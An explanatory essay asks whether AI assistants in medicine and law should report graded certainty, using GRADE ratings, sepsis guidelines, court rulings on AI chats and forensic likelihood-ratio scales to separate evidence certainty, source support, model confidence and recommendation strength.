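# Should AI assistants in medicine and law adopt graded certainty-of-evidence frameworks?

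## What is being graded when an adviser says how sure it is

AI assistants in medicine and law use large language models to answer questions for clinicians, patients, lawyers and clients. Graded certainty frameworks are fixed scales with written rules for choosing a level. Guideline panels, forensic scientists and some lawyers use them to tell readers how much support a conclusion has. In the best known, GRADE, medical panels rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Whether AI assistants should adopt such scales depends first on what the scale would measure, because an adviser can honestly answer "how sure are you?" in more than one way.

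Suppose two professionals consult an AI assistant in 2026. An emergency physician asks whether a patient who probably has septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, should get antibiotics within the hour. The assistant says yes. A lawyer whose client used a public chatbot to prepare for a lawsuit asks whether the other side can demand the chats. The assistant says that it depends on the court and that the client should stop using the chatbot for this. Both professionals then ask how sure it is.

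### Four answers to the same question

They may want to know how good the underlying evidence or authority is. For the physician, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) rate the certainty of evidence for the one-hour target as very low, the bottom of the GRADE scale. Certainty of evidence means how confident one can be, given a body of studies, that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The lawyer's authority is recent and divided. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* describes two federal rulings from 10 February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York court gave no protection to documents that a criminal defendant had generated with a public AI tool. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court protected a self-represented civil litigant's ChatGPT exchanges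 as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. The Texas Business Court later agreed with the Michigan court and expressly rejected *Heppner*'s reasoning, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). All three are trial-level courts, and none binds the others.

A more suspicious user wants to know about source support, or whether the cited document contains what the answer attributes to it. The sepsis guideline sets the one-hour target for septic shock and for probable or definite sepsis. For possible sepsis without shock, the panel suggests a rapid investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. An assistant that applied the one-hour target to everyone with suspected sepsis would be citing the guideline for a recommendation it doesn't contain. Secondhand accounts can easily lead to this mistake.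 Kathryn Pendleton, an intensive care director quoted in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, said the panel had "backed off a bit" from the one-hour instruction, while UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching series for emergency physicians, lists both the one-hour and the three-hour advice among the things that stayed the same. The two accounts give different impressions of the guideline.

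Another thing being graded is model confidence, the probability an assistant states or implies that its own answer is correct. An assistant with the guideline open could reasonably put 99% on "the panel recommends antibiotics within an hour and rates the evidence very low". That 99% does not apply to "antibiotics within the hour will improve this patient's chance of survival", but a physician may think it does if the answer ends with only "99% confident".

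Finally, the user may be asking how firmly the assistant advises acting. Guideline panels call this the strength of a recommendation and judge it separately from the certainty of the evidence. The sepsis panel writes "recommend" for firm advice and "suggest" for weaker advice. It *recommends* antibiotics within the hour despite the very low rating of the evidence. For patients already on escalating doses of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, it only *suggests* adding a second drug, vasopressin, although that evidence is rated moderate. The panel can give weaker advice on better evidence because, as NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* notes, it also weighed cost, equity, feasibility and patient values.

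The legal example is similar. *Heppner* was one trial court's ruling on a question the court considered new. The National Law Review (2026) reported that law firms across the country responded by warning clients against using consumer AI tools. That advice seems sensible even though little authority supports it, because a client loses little by avoiding a chatbot but could lose the case by revealing a defence strategy to the other side.

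### Cases where the answers come apart

A right answer can rest on a bad source. In the English housing case *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), a homeless man with kidney disease challenged the council's refusal to house him, and his barrister's pleading cited five cases that did not exist. The judge called one of its arguments, that the council had failed to consider the medical evidence, "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", but the case cited for it was fake. He made no finding on whether the barrister had used AI, though the example is relevant either way. A checker who assessed only whether the argument was sound would have missed the fake citation.

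The barrister also misread a real source in the same pleading. She wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 obliged the council to provide interim housing. The council's lawyer answered that the subsection uses "may", not "must", and the barrister did not argue to the court that the pleading was correct. She then offered a different case in place of one of the fake cases, without supplying a copy. Ritchie remarked that the court could not know whether that case existed or, if it did, whether it supported the proposition.

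Checking that a reference exists is the easier of those two checks, and at least one medical product does well on it. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, put 150 standardized prompts to OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions with references, and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not test whether the references support the clinical claims attached to them, which a physician acting on the answer would most want to know.

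A lawyer who misreads *Heppner* can still give sound advice, such as telling a client to avoid consumer chatbots because "the court held that using AI destroys privilege". The court did not hold that. According to the National Law Review, the ruling depended on two facts: the tool's consumer terms allowed training on the user's text and possible disclosure to third parties, and no attorney had directed the work. The misreading does harm when a client whose attorney did direct the work, on a system with stricter terms, asks whether those documents are privileged.

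Good support can also fail to last. In 1935 the US Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2025 Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. A federal judge cited the precedent in reinstating her, and an appeals court upheld the decision, the ABA Journal reported. That September the Supreme Court let the firing stand for the time being and, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, agreed to hear arguments on overturning the precedent. The Court overturned it by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

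A lawyer advising a commissioner in October 2025 could have defended saying both "strong authority" and "you will probably lose." The authority was a Supreme Court decision that the Court had not yet overruled, and two lower courts had just relied on it. But the chance of winning was much worse than this implied, because the Supreme Court, the only court able to overrule the decision, had announced that it would consider doing so. A single confidence rating could have conveyed only one of these judgments.

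Medical ratings change too, sometimes when the advice does not. UMEM Educational Pearls notes that the 2026 sepsis panel lowered its certainty about corticosteroids in septic shock from moderate to low but still suggests giving them. An assistant that had learned the older rating would now give the right advice with an outdated grade.

### Calibration

An evaluator can score model confidence more directly than the other three answers. The measure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and states 80% confidence in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of the answers will be right. If only 60 are right, the assistant is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size, because with independent questions and a true success rate of 80%, the number of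 right answers would usually fall between about 72 and 88.

An assistant can be well calibrated and still give the user no idea which answers to check. If it gets 60 out of 100 answers right, the developer could relabel every answer "60%", and the figures would match the results perfectly. A more useful assistant would put 90% on 50 of the answers and get 45 right, and put 30% on the other 50 and get 15 right. It would still be calibrated and get 60 right, but the user could tell which answers most need checking.

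All this requires an answer key, preferably for the questions people really ask. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that evaluators have tested clinical AI tools largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. They built a blinded evaluation from 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence. Even if an assistant is right on 80% of the exam questions it says it is 80% sure about, its stated certainty may be well off on messy questions about real patients.

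Ratings of evidence can't be scored this way, because they describe what the studies can show. The survival of the patient who got antibiotics within the hour neither confirms nor refutes a rating of "very low". Testing that rating takes later and better studies.

### Who is asking, and what they can see

These distinctions matter more because many people rely on the answers. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding physicians used AI in at least one way in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which rose from 13% in 2024 to 39%. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November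 2026 more than half of physicians told Doximity, a company that sells software to them, that they used AI daily.

Usage records are better evidence than surveys. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians submitted 270 million queries in that period. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own expertise. A French-language post for Swiss physicians, *OpenEvidence* (2026), puts the share of such questions at 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty, and adds that three of the study's authors work for the company.

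Surveys suggest that lawyers are not far behind. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly and 47% at least three times a week, up from 27% in 2025. Legal research is among the top four uses. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on more than 700 respondents, and LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found 94% adoption among 543 UK legal professionals. Using AI at all is a looser test than using it every week, so the Law360 figures better indicate how much lawyers rely on it.

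These users get answers in prose, and good prose hides differences in how well each claim is supported. Suppose an assistant summarizes two pieces of sepsis advice as "Do not use starches for resuscitation. Give antibiotics within the hour." The panel issued both as firm recommendations, so the summary is accurate but incomplete. The evidence against starches is of high certainty and the evidence for the one-hour target is of very low certainty, but a reader couldn't tell that from the wording.

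Fluent writing can sway experts too. In one comparison of AI tools, physicians ranked responses to 100 real clinical questions on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which tool had written each one. The researcher Ghassemi told JMIR, a medical journal, that this kind of holistic ranking favors frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) because they are more fluent and conversational. That is one researcher's interpretation, not a measurement, but it fits what happened in the London courtroom, where Ritchie read out a passage built on an invented case and commented, "That sounds fine." Bhavisa Patel, a technology director at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, gave LexisNexis a similar warning about AI work that merely "looks polished".

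References help less than they appear to. As summarized in *OpenEvidence*, the editorial that accompanied the OpenEvidence usage study warned that a citation does not guarantee that the source was interpreted correctly or applied correctly to the patient. Clinicians might notice a misread trial in their own field, but the usage figures suggest that many users are asking about other fields.

A grade printed beside each claim would at least make the differences visible. The question is whether a published grading procedure can constrain what an assistant says, and which of four things it would grade: the evidence, the source's support for the claim, the assistant's chance of being right, or the firmness of its advice. Existing scales measure different things. GRADE rates bodies of evidence and treats the strength of advice as a separate judgment. Forensic scales express how many times more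 probable a finding is under one proposition than under its rival. Lawyers' opinion levels, such as "should" or "more likely than not", state how likely a court is to uphold a position. Nobody designed any of these scales to check a citation against its source or to measure how often a piece of software is wrong. And when an assistant writes "certainty: low", the user can't tell whether it copied the rating from a panel, applied the panel's rules to the studies itself, or just produced a phrase that sounded careful.

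## How GRADE rates the certainty of medical evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a written procedure for rating how well a body of studies supports a conclusion about one outcome. More than 110 organizations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization (WHO), according to *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024). Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, requires its authors to use it.

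Evidence of a larger benefit can receive a lower GRADE rating. *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera* (Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues, 2024) combined two trials of Shanchol, a two-dose oral vaccine. After one year, vaccinated people had 0.63 times the cholera risk of unvaccinated people, and the reviewers rated the evidence high. After two years, they had 0.36 times the risk, but the reviewers rated that evidence moderate. The difference comes from choices that GRADE leaves to the rater, which an AI assistant applying the procedure would also have to make.

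### Framing the question

A rater starts by defining the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains this structure in detail. For the cholera vaccine Shanchol, the population was healthy children and adults in places where cholera is common, the comparison was a placebo or no vaccine, and the main outcome was laboratory-confirmed cholera.

GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, uses compression stockings on long flights as an example. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in the deep veins is of high certainty, while the evidence is of moderate certainty for clots in the surface veins and low certainty for swelling. None of the 2,821 passengers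 in the trials developed a deep clot with symptoms, so the trials give no estimate of the effect on the outcome that travellers probably worry about most. An assistant that answered "Do flight socks work?" with "yes (high certainty)" would be applying the grade for one outcome to all of them.

The rating can also depend on the purpose of the question. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt discuss six observational studies in which people who ate breakfast cereal had a 15% lower risk of death. Someone asking whether eating cereal prevents deaths should rate this evidence very low, while someone asking only whether cereal eaters tend to live longer, for whatever reason, should rate it moderate.

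### Choosing a threshold

A certainty rating always refers to a threshold or range, so the rater has to choose one. The usual choices are the null, which means no effect, and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how this choice can change the rating. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If reviewers ask only whether the drugs prevent any deaths, the evidence keeps its rating because the whole interval shows fewer deaths. If they ask whether the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, the evidence loses a level because the interval includes effects smaller than that. With a minimal important difference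 of 5 per 1,000, the evidence would keep its rating.

The minimal important difference has to be an absolute number, because halving a risk can mean going from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. Choosing it is a value judgment, and evidence about what patients value is usually thin. Many reviewers therefore prefer to use the null as the threshold, but they can't always avoid choosing a minimal important difference. In *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues describe a review of stricter blood pressure targets in which the estimate was zero fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 10 fewer to 10 more. Rating certainty in a benefit makes little sense when the best estimate is no effect. They advise rating certainty in "little or no effect" instead, but the rater then has to decide how large a little effect can be. If 5 deaths per 1,000 would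 matter, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, and the rater should lower the certainty by one level or perhaps two.

Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt want reviewers to set their thresholds in advance so that the results don't influence the choice. This is awkward for an AI assistant, which would normally look up the results before grading them. A developer could avoid this by fixing thresholds for common outcomes beforehand, though someone would still have to choose them.

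### Where the rating starts, and what lowers it

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low because patients who choose or receive a treatment outside a trial may differ from other patients in ways that nobody measured. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for finding bias in non-randomized studies, may start evidence from those studies at high too, but they should then normally take off two levels for the lack of randomization. The rater then assesses the five GRADE domains. A serious problem in a domain usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, and the lowest possible rating is very low.

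To assess risk of bias, raters check whether staff could have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get, who knew what each patient was taking, and how many patients were missing from the results. They also decide how many faults put a study at high risk. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one review team that classed a trial as high risk if it failed a single item, while others reviewing observational studies allowed one failure out of seven items or two out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues think a cut-off of one or two failures is reasonable and anything looser is questionable, but they concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

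The cholera review made such a judgment about one of the Shanchol trials, in Dhaka, which had no placebo, so participants knew whether they had been vaccinated. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues still rated the trial at low risk of bias from the lack of blinding, partly because the trial team had analysed a different diarrhoeal infection and found no sign that bias explained the vaccine's apparent effect. The judgment seems fair, though a stricter rater could have disagreed.

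Inconsistency means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to look at how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and which side of the chosen threshold they fall on. The I² statistic gives the share of the variation between studies that chance doesn't account for, but it can mislead. In 13 trials of a local painkiller after knee replacement, I² was about 95%, which suggests serious inconsistency. Yet 12 of the trials favoured the painkiller, so a rater who asks only whether it reduces pain has no reason to lower the certainty rating by a level. A rater who asks whether it reduces pain by at least 10 points out of 100 does have a reason, because only eight of the 13 trials showed a reduction that large.

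*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) covers indirectness, a mismatch between the question and the available studies. The trials may have enrolled different patients or measured a blood test result instead of an illness. Cholera vaccines are a good example. Shanchol's manufacturer decided to stop making it by the end of 2023, so someone asking about vaccination today is more likely to get Euvichol-Plus. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues found no trials that counted cholera cases among people who took Euvichol-Plus. They consider it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results, since the two vaccines share a formula and produce comparable antibody responses. They are probably right, but the published "high" rating is for Shanchol. An assistant that applied it to Euvichol-Plus would be making an undisclosed judgment about indirectness.

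Raters judge imprecision mainly by whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold. They also check whether large effects are based on too few participants, because large effects in small trials often shrink when other researchers repeat the work. If a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than 30% or 40%, the rater compares the number of participants with the number that a single well-planned trial would need. To detect a 25% reduction with the usual error rates, such a trial would need roughly 4,000 people if the untreated risk is 10%, but more than 40,000 if it is 1%.

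Publication bias is the hardest domain to inspect because the evidence is missing. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of 14 mostly industry-sponsored trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, which showed large benefits but enrolled only 1,432 patients in total. Unpublished failures would not be surprising in that case. Statistical tests for publication bias need a fair number of studies. The cholera reviewers planned to run one only if they had at least 10 studies for an outcome, and they found five trials in all. When a review reports no deduction for publication bias, the reviewers may just have been unable to test for it.

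### What raises it

Raters can also move evidence up, mainly when it comes from non-randomized studies. They have three possible reasons:

- The effect is large. Observational studies of bicycle helmets put the odds of a head injury at 0.31 times those of riders without one, and unmeasured differences between cyclists are unlikely to explain all of that. Schünemann and colleagues suggest a rating of moderate.
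- The effect grows with the dose. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of cardiovascular events by a factor of 1.33 at lower doses and 2.19 at higher ones.
- The likely biases point the wrong way. For-profit hospitals had higher death rates than non-profit ones even though their patients were probably healthier, so the true gap may be larger than the studies suggest.

### Why the two-year cholera result lost a level

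The Shanchol trials took place in Kolkata and Dhaka. The table also includes the review's results for Dukoral, an older cholera vaccine tested in Peru.

| Vaccine and follow-up | Risk ratio in each trial | Pooled risk ratio (95% interval) | I² | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanchol, 1 year | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.85) | 0% | High |
| Shanchol, 2 years | 0.24, 0.55 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81) | 95% | Moderate |
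| Shanchol, 5 years | 0.20 | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) | One trial | High |
| Dukoral, 5 months and 2 years | 0.14, 0.39 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.65) | 96% | High |

Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues lowered the certainty rating by one level for inconsistency. The two trials roughly agreed at one year, but at two years the vaccine had prevented 76% of cases in Kolkata and 45% in Dhaka. The reviewers could not explain the gap, though they noted that the trials differed only in the size of the benefit.

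Whether that justifies lowering the rating by a level depends on what the rating means. The review's tables use an older definition, under which "high" means that the true effect lies close to the estimate. By that standard the deduction makes sense, since 76% and 45% can't both be close to the pooled figure of 64%. Under the newer definition, with the threshold set at no effect, both trials' confidence intervals lie entirely on the side of benefit. Guyatt and colleagues would be less inclined to lower the rating then.

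The Dukoral rating is harder to reconcile with this. The results of those trials differed about as much, with 86% and 61% of cases prevented, but the evidence kept its high rating. One trial followed soldiers for five months and the other followed a general population for two years and gave a booster, which may explain the difference. But the reviewers had too little data for subgroup analyses, and they justified keeping the rating by saying that limitations in the studies' design had not affected the outcome. It is hard to interpret the rules in a way that produces both ratings.

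The five-year result comes from the Kolkata trial alone, so it can't be marked down for inconsistency between trials. Shanchol's two-year evidence lost a level for inconsistency, which was possible only because there was a second trial.

Using a minimal important difference would change the rating again. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 unvaccinated people catch cholera within two years, and that a health ministry considers one case prevented per 1,000 people the smallest worthwhile benefit. (Both numbers are invented.) Kolkata's result would then mean 1.5 fewer cases per 1,000 and Dhaka's 0.9 fewer. These fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the deduction for inconsistency would stand. The pooled interval, from 1.7 to 0.4 fewer, would also cross the threshold, and a strict rater could take off another level for imprecision. That would largely count the same disagreement twice, since the interval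 is wide mainly because the trials differ. Still, raters could use the same data from 168,540 people to justify a rating of high, moderate or low in writing. This example doesn't show how often real raters disagree, but it does show that readers need to know the threshold when an assistant reports a grade.

### The wording that goes with each level

GRADE ties each level to a form of words. Guyatt and colleagues give these versions:

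| Certainty | Threshold: no effect | Threshold: minimal important difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Treatment improves the outcome | Treatment has an important benefit (or little to no benefit) |
| Moderate | Treatment likely improves the outcome | Treatment likely has an important benefit (or little to no benefit) |
| Low | Treatment may improve the outcome | Treatment may have an important benefit (or little to no benefit) |
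| Very low | We are very uncertain | We are very uncertain |

Many reviewers write "probably" instead of "likely". The overview *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, for instance, uses "reduces" for high certainty, "probably reduces" for moderate and "may reduce" for low.

Authors don't always follow the scheme. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues write that two doses of Shanchol "reduces" cases of cholera at one year and at two years, although the two-year evidence is only of moderate certainty and calls for "probably reduces". The grade appears in brackets after the numbers, but an assistant that paraphrased the sentence and dropped the brackets would present moderate-certainty evidence as high-certainty, and checking the sentence against its source would not reveal the error.

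The wording can also influence the rating. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. When raters can't decide whether to take off one level or two, Guyatt and colleagues advise them to ask whether "likely" or "may" better describes the result. They choose "may" here, so they take off two levels. This is sensible advice for an experienced methodologist, but riskier for a language model, which can easily produce a suitable-sounding phrase first and a matching grade afterwards.

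### The 2025 simplification

GRADE's guidance had accumulated over 20 years of papers, some of them out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) presents a seven-part series in the medical journal BMJ as a concise replacement for most users. Core GRADE drops the extra thresholds for moderate and large effects and keeps only the null and the minimal important difference. Users classify each study as having low or high risk of bias, and they need not consider rating down two levels for inconsistency. The flow charts make Core GRADE easier to program than the older guidance, but a rater still has to make value judgments in choosing the minimal important difference and deciding how many faults make a study high risk.

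### Why the strength of a recommendation is separate

A panel makes a strong recommendation when it judges that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, and a conditional one when it judges that many would but a fair number wouldn't. Certainty of evidence is only one factor in that choice. For example, there may be high-certainty evidence that a cancer drug both prolongs life and causes serious toxicity, and patients could still reasonably disagree about taking it.

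Low certainty should usually lead to a conditional recommendation, and *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) allows exceptions only in special circumstances. Panels have often made strong recommendations despite low certainty. Alexander and colleagues (2014) examined 43 WHO guidelines that used GRADE and found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations (55%) relied on evidence of low or very low certainty. Brito and colleagues (2013) found a similar share, 121 of 206, in guidelines from the Endocrine Society, a US-based association of hormone specialists.

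GRADE lists five situations that can justify such a recommendation:

- The patient may die, and weak evidence suggests that the treatment helps.
- The benefit is doubtful, but the harm or cost is well established, as with whole-body scans that look for cancer in healthy people. The strong recommendation is then against the treatment.
- Two treatments may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
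- Two treatments clearly work equally well, and one may be more dangerous.
- The benefit is well established but modest, and weak evidence points to a catastrophic harm.

The one-hour antibiotic target for septic shock seems to fit the life-threatening case on the list. Brito and colleagues could match only 35 of the 121 Endocrine Society recommendations to any case on the list. Critics object that unjustified strong recommendations hide uncertainty from patients and make it harder to run the trials that could resolve it. When Alexander and colleagues later interviewed people who had worked on WHO guidelines, some feared that governments would ignore a conditional recommendation. That fear is understandable, but a panel that overstates the strength of a recommendation to get attention makes the label less informative wherever it is used, including in the answers of any assistant that repeats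 it.

### Two other American scales

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, uses a single letter grade for both the certainty and the size of a service's net benefit. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, a B means at least moderate certainty of at least a moderate net benefit, and a C means the net benefit is small. Services the Task Force recommends against get a D. If certainty is low, it gives an "I" for insufficient evidence and makes no recommendation. The Task Force therefore can't issue strong advice on weak evidence, but readers can't tell from a B alone whether the service fell short of an A because of the certainty of the evidence or the size of the benefit.

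The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, like GRADE, rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence. Their class of recommendation runs from 1 (strong) through 2a to 2b (weak), with 3 for treatments that don't help or do harm. Their level of evidence runs from A, for several good randomized trials, to C, for limited data or expert opinion. Any class can go with any level, so a Class 1 recommendation may rest on expert opinion alone.

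The scales also use the same words differently. In an American Heart Association guideline, "may be reasonable" means a weak recommendation, regardless of how certain the evidence is, while in a GRADE review, "may reduce" means the evidence is of low certainty and doesn't recommend anything. An assistant that drew on both for one heart patient could use "may" in both senses in the same paragraph.

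## How forensic experts grade support with likelihood ratios

GRADE rates what studies of many patients show about an average effect, but a court usually has to decide about a single event, such as whether the defendant's shoe left a print at a burglary. Many forensic scientists grade their findings with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if one proposition is true than if a competing one is. They often translate the number into a phrase from a fixed list, such as "moderate support". The same arithmetic applies to some medical questions, including what a positive test means for one patient.

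### The ratio and the odds

In symbols, the likelihood ratio is

LR = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

E stands for the findings, H1 and H2 are the rival propositions, and the upright bar means "if". The findings support H1 if the ratio is above 1 and H2 if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the findings are equally probable under both propositions and support neither.

Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the findings on the odds:

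posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H2 before anyone considers the findings. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards.

Suppose a court puts the prior odds that the defendant's shoe left the print at 1 to 1,000, perhaps because 1,000 other shoes in town could have left it just as easily. A footwear examiner reports a likelihood ratio of 450. The posterior odds are 450 × 1/1,000 = 0.45, which is a probability of 0.45/1.45, or about 31%. If one shoe in 450 would leave a print like this, about two of the other 1,000 shoes would too, so the defendant's shoe is one of roughly three candidates. If the examiner had instead reported a ratio of 4.5, the posterior odds would be 0.0045 and the probability would be below 0.5%.

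*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) makes the judge or jury responsible for the odds in this equation and the scientist responsible for the likelihood ratio. In one of its examples, the DNA in an athlete's urine sample doesn't match the athlete's profile but shares many features with it. A scientist can calculate how probable that result is if the urine came from the athlete's sister. The probability that it did come from a sister also depends on whether the athlete has one, which the scientist can't learn from the sample.

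Leaving the prior odds to the court also prevents double counting. If a DNA scientist became more confident because an eyewitness had identified the defendant, jurors who heard from both would count the identification twice.

### Mistaking the ratio for the answer

In the example, a likelihood ratio of 450 gives a 31% probability that the defendant's shoe left the print. Misreading the ratio as odds of 450 to 1 gives 99.8%. The same mistake with a ratio of 4.5 turns a probability of less than 0.5% into 82%. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming prior odds of 1, meaning that before anyone examined the print, the defendant's shoe was as likely as not to have left it. Lawyers call the mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, though Hicks and colleagues note that defence lawyers, judges and journalists make it just as often.

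Cuellar works through a murder case, with details changed for privacy. The victim's jacket was missing a zipper pull tab, and a year later police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. The prosecution argued that the tab must have come from the jacket. A store employee had ordered 5 million of these zippers for the state in the year before the killing, and Cuellar guesses that there were 100 times as many tabs of other kinds. A random tab would match about 1% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 101. If every tab in the state was equally likely to end up in that backyard, the prior odds that the tab came from the jacket were 1 to 505 million, and the posterior odds were about 1 to 5 million. The police presumably had other reasons to suspect the defendant, so a jury could start from much higher prior odds, but it would have to base them on the rest of the evidence.

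The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the latest official guidance for England and Wales, suggests a standard warning for expert reports that the level of support doesn't show which proposition is more likely to be true. Experts still make the mistake of saying which is more likely, especially when lawyers ask them how DNA got somewhere. Kennedy and Champod (2026), in *Current state*, cite a survey of 54 US DNA experts on such questions, in which 53% said they would give general answers and 45% said they would decline to answer. The general answers often called one scenario more probable than another.

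Even a correct probability about the source of a trace isn't a probability of guilt. An Australian court convicted Farah Jama of rape when the only evidence against him was DNA from a swab. The DNA matched his profile, but a later investigation showed that it had reached the swab through contamination in a hospital examination room. A likelihood ratio in the billions for "this is Jama's DNA" could have been correct and still had no bearing on whether he had committed a crime.

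### Putting the ratio into words

Few jurors would know what to do with a ratio of 450, so several bodies publish scales that express ratios in words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes included one in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), which built on a 2009 standard from the Association of Forensic Science Providers. The Forensic Science Regulator's scale is for ratios that experts estimate from limited data. SWGDAM (2025), a working group of US and Canadian DNA specialists, has a third.

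| Likelihood ratio | Europe | England and Wales | US and Canada (DNA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No support either way | No more probable | Uninformative |
| 2 to 3 | Weak support | No more probable | Limited support |
| 3 to 10 | Weak support | Slightly more probable | Limited support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | More probable | Limited support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Much more probable | Moderate support |
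| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Very much more probable | Moderate support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | No phrase given | Strong support |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | No phrase given | Very strong support |

"Moderate support" means a likelihood ratio of 10 to 100 in Europe and 100 to 10,000 on the DNA scale, so the two ranges share only an endpoint. The same is true of "strong support". ENFSI also offers a second set of phrases, in which "much more probable" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. In England and Wales, that phrase now means 100 to 1,000. An AI assistant that used any of these phrases would also have to name the scale.

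The bodies also disagree about small ratios. The Regulator tells experts to say that ratios up to about 3 are no help. SWGDAM rejects any such "inconclusive zone" and wants laboratories to report ratios however close they are to 1, partly because weak findings may favour the defence. SWGDAM seems right in principle, because three independent findings with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 27. But an expert with little data may struggle to tell a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 1.

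Multiplying ratios is valid only if the findings are independent under each proposition. Suppose the burglar's print shows a rare sole pattern, with a ratio of 450, and a large shoe size, with a ratio of 4.5. The product is 2,025, which would raise the probability in the earlier example from 31% to 67%. But if the manufacturer sells that sole only in large sizes, the size adds no further support and the probability should stay at 31%. The Regulator warns that a jury or investigator may not be able to spot this kind of overlap.

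### Where the numbers come from

Under the Regulator's approach, the form of the answer depends on the data behind it. An expert with good data reports the ratio, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more. An expert with limited data that another expert can inspect gives an order of magnitude and a phrase. An expert with only experience gives just the phrase, without implying a number, and admits that other experts may disagree. ENFSI, by contrast, wants experts to put a number on each probability even when they rely on experience, and then choose the phrase that fits the ratio. SWGDAM wants laboratories to give the number whenever they use a phrase, which is easier to require for DNA because databases record how common each genetic feature is.

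The Regulator's rule seems safer for opinions based on experience, because a guessed likelihood ratio of 450 looks the same on the page as a measured one, and a language model can write either just as easily.

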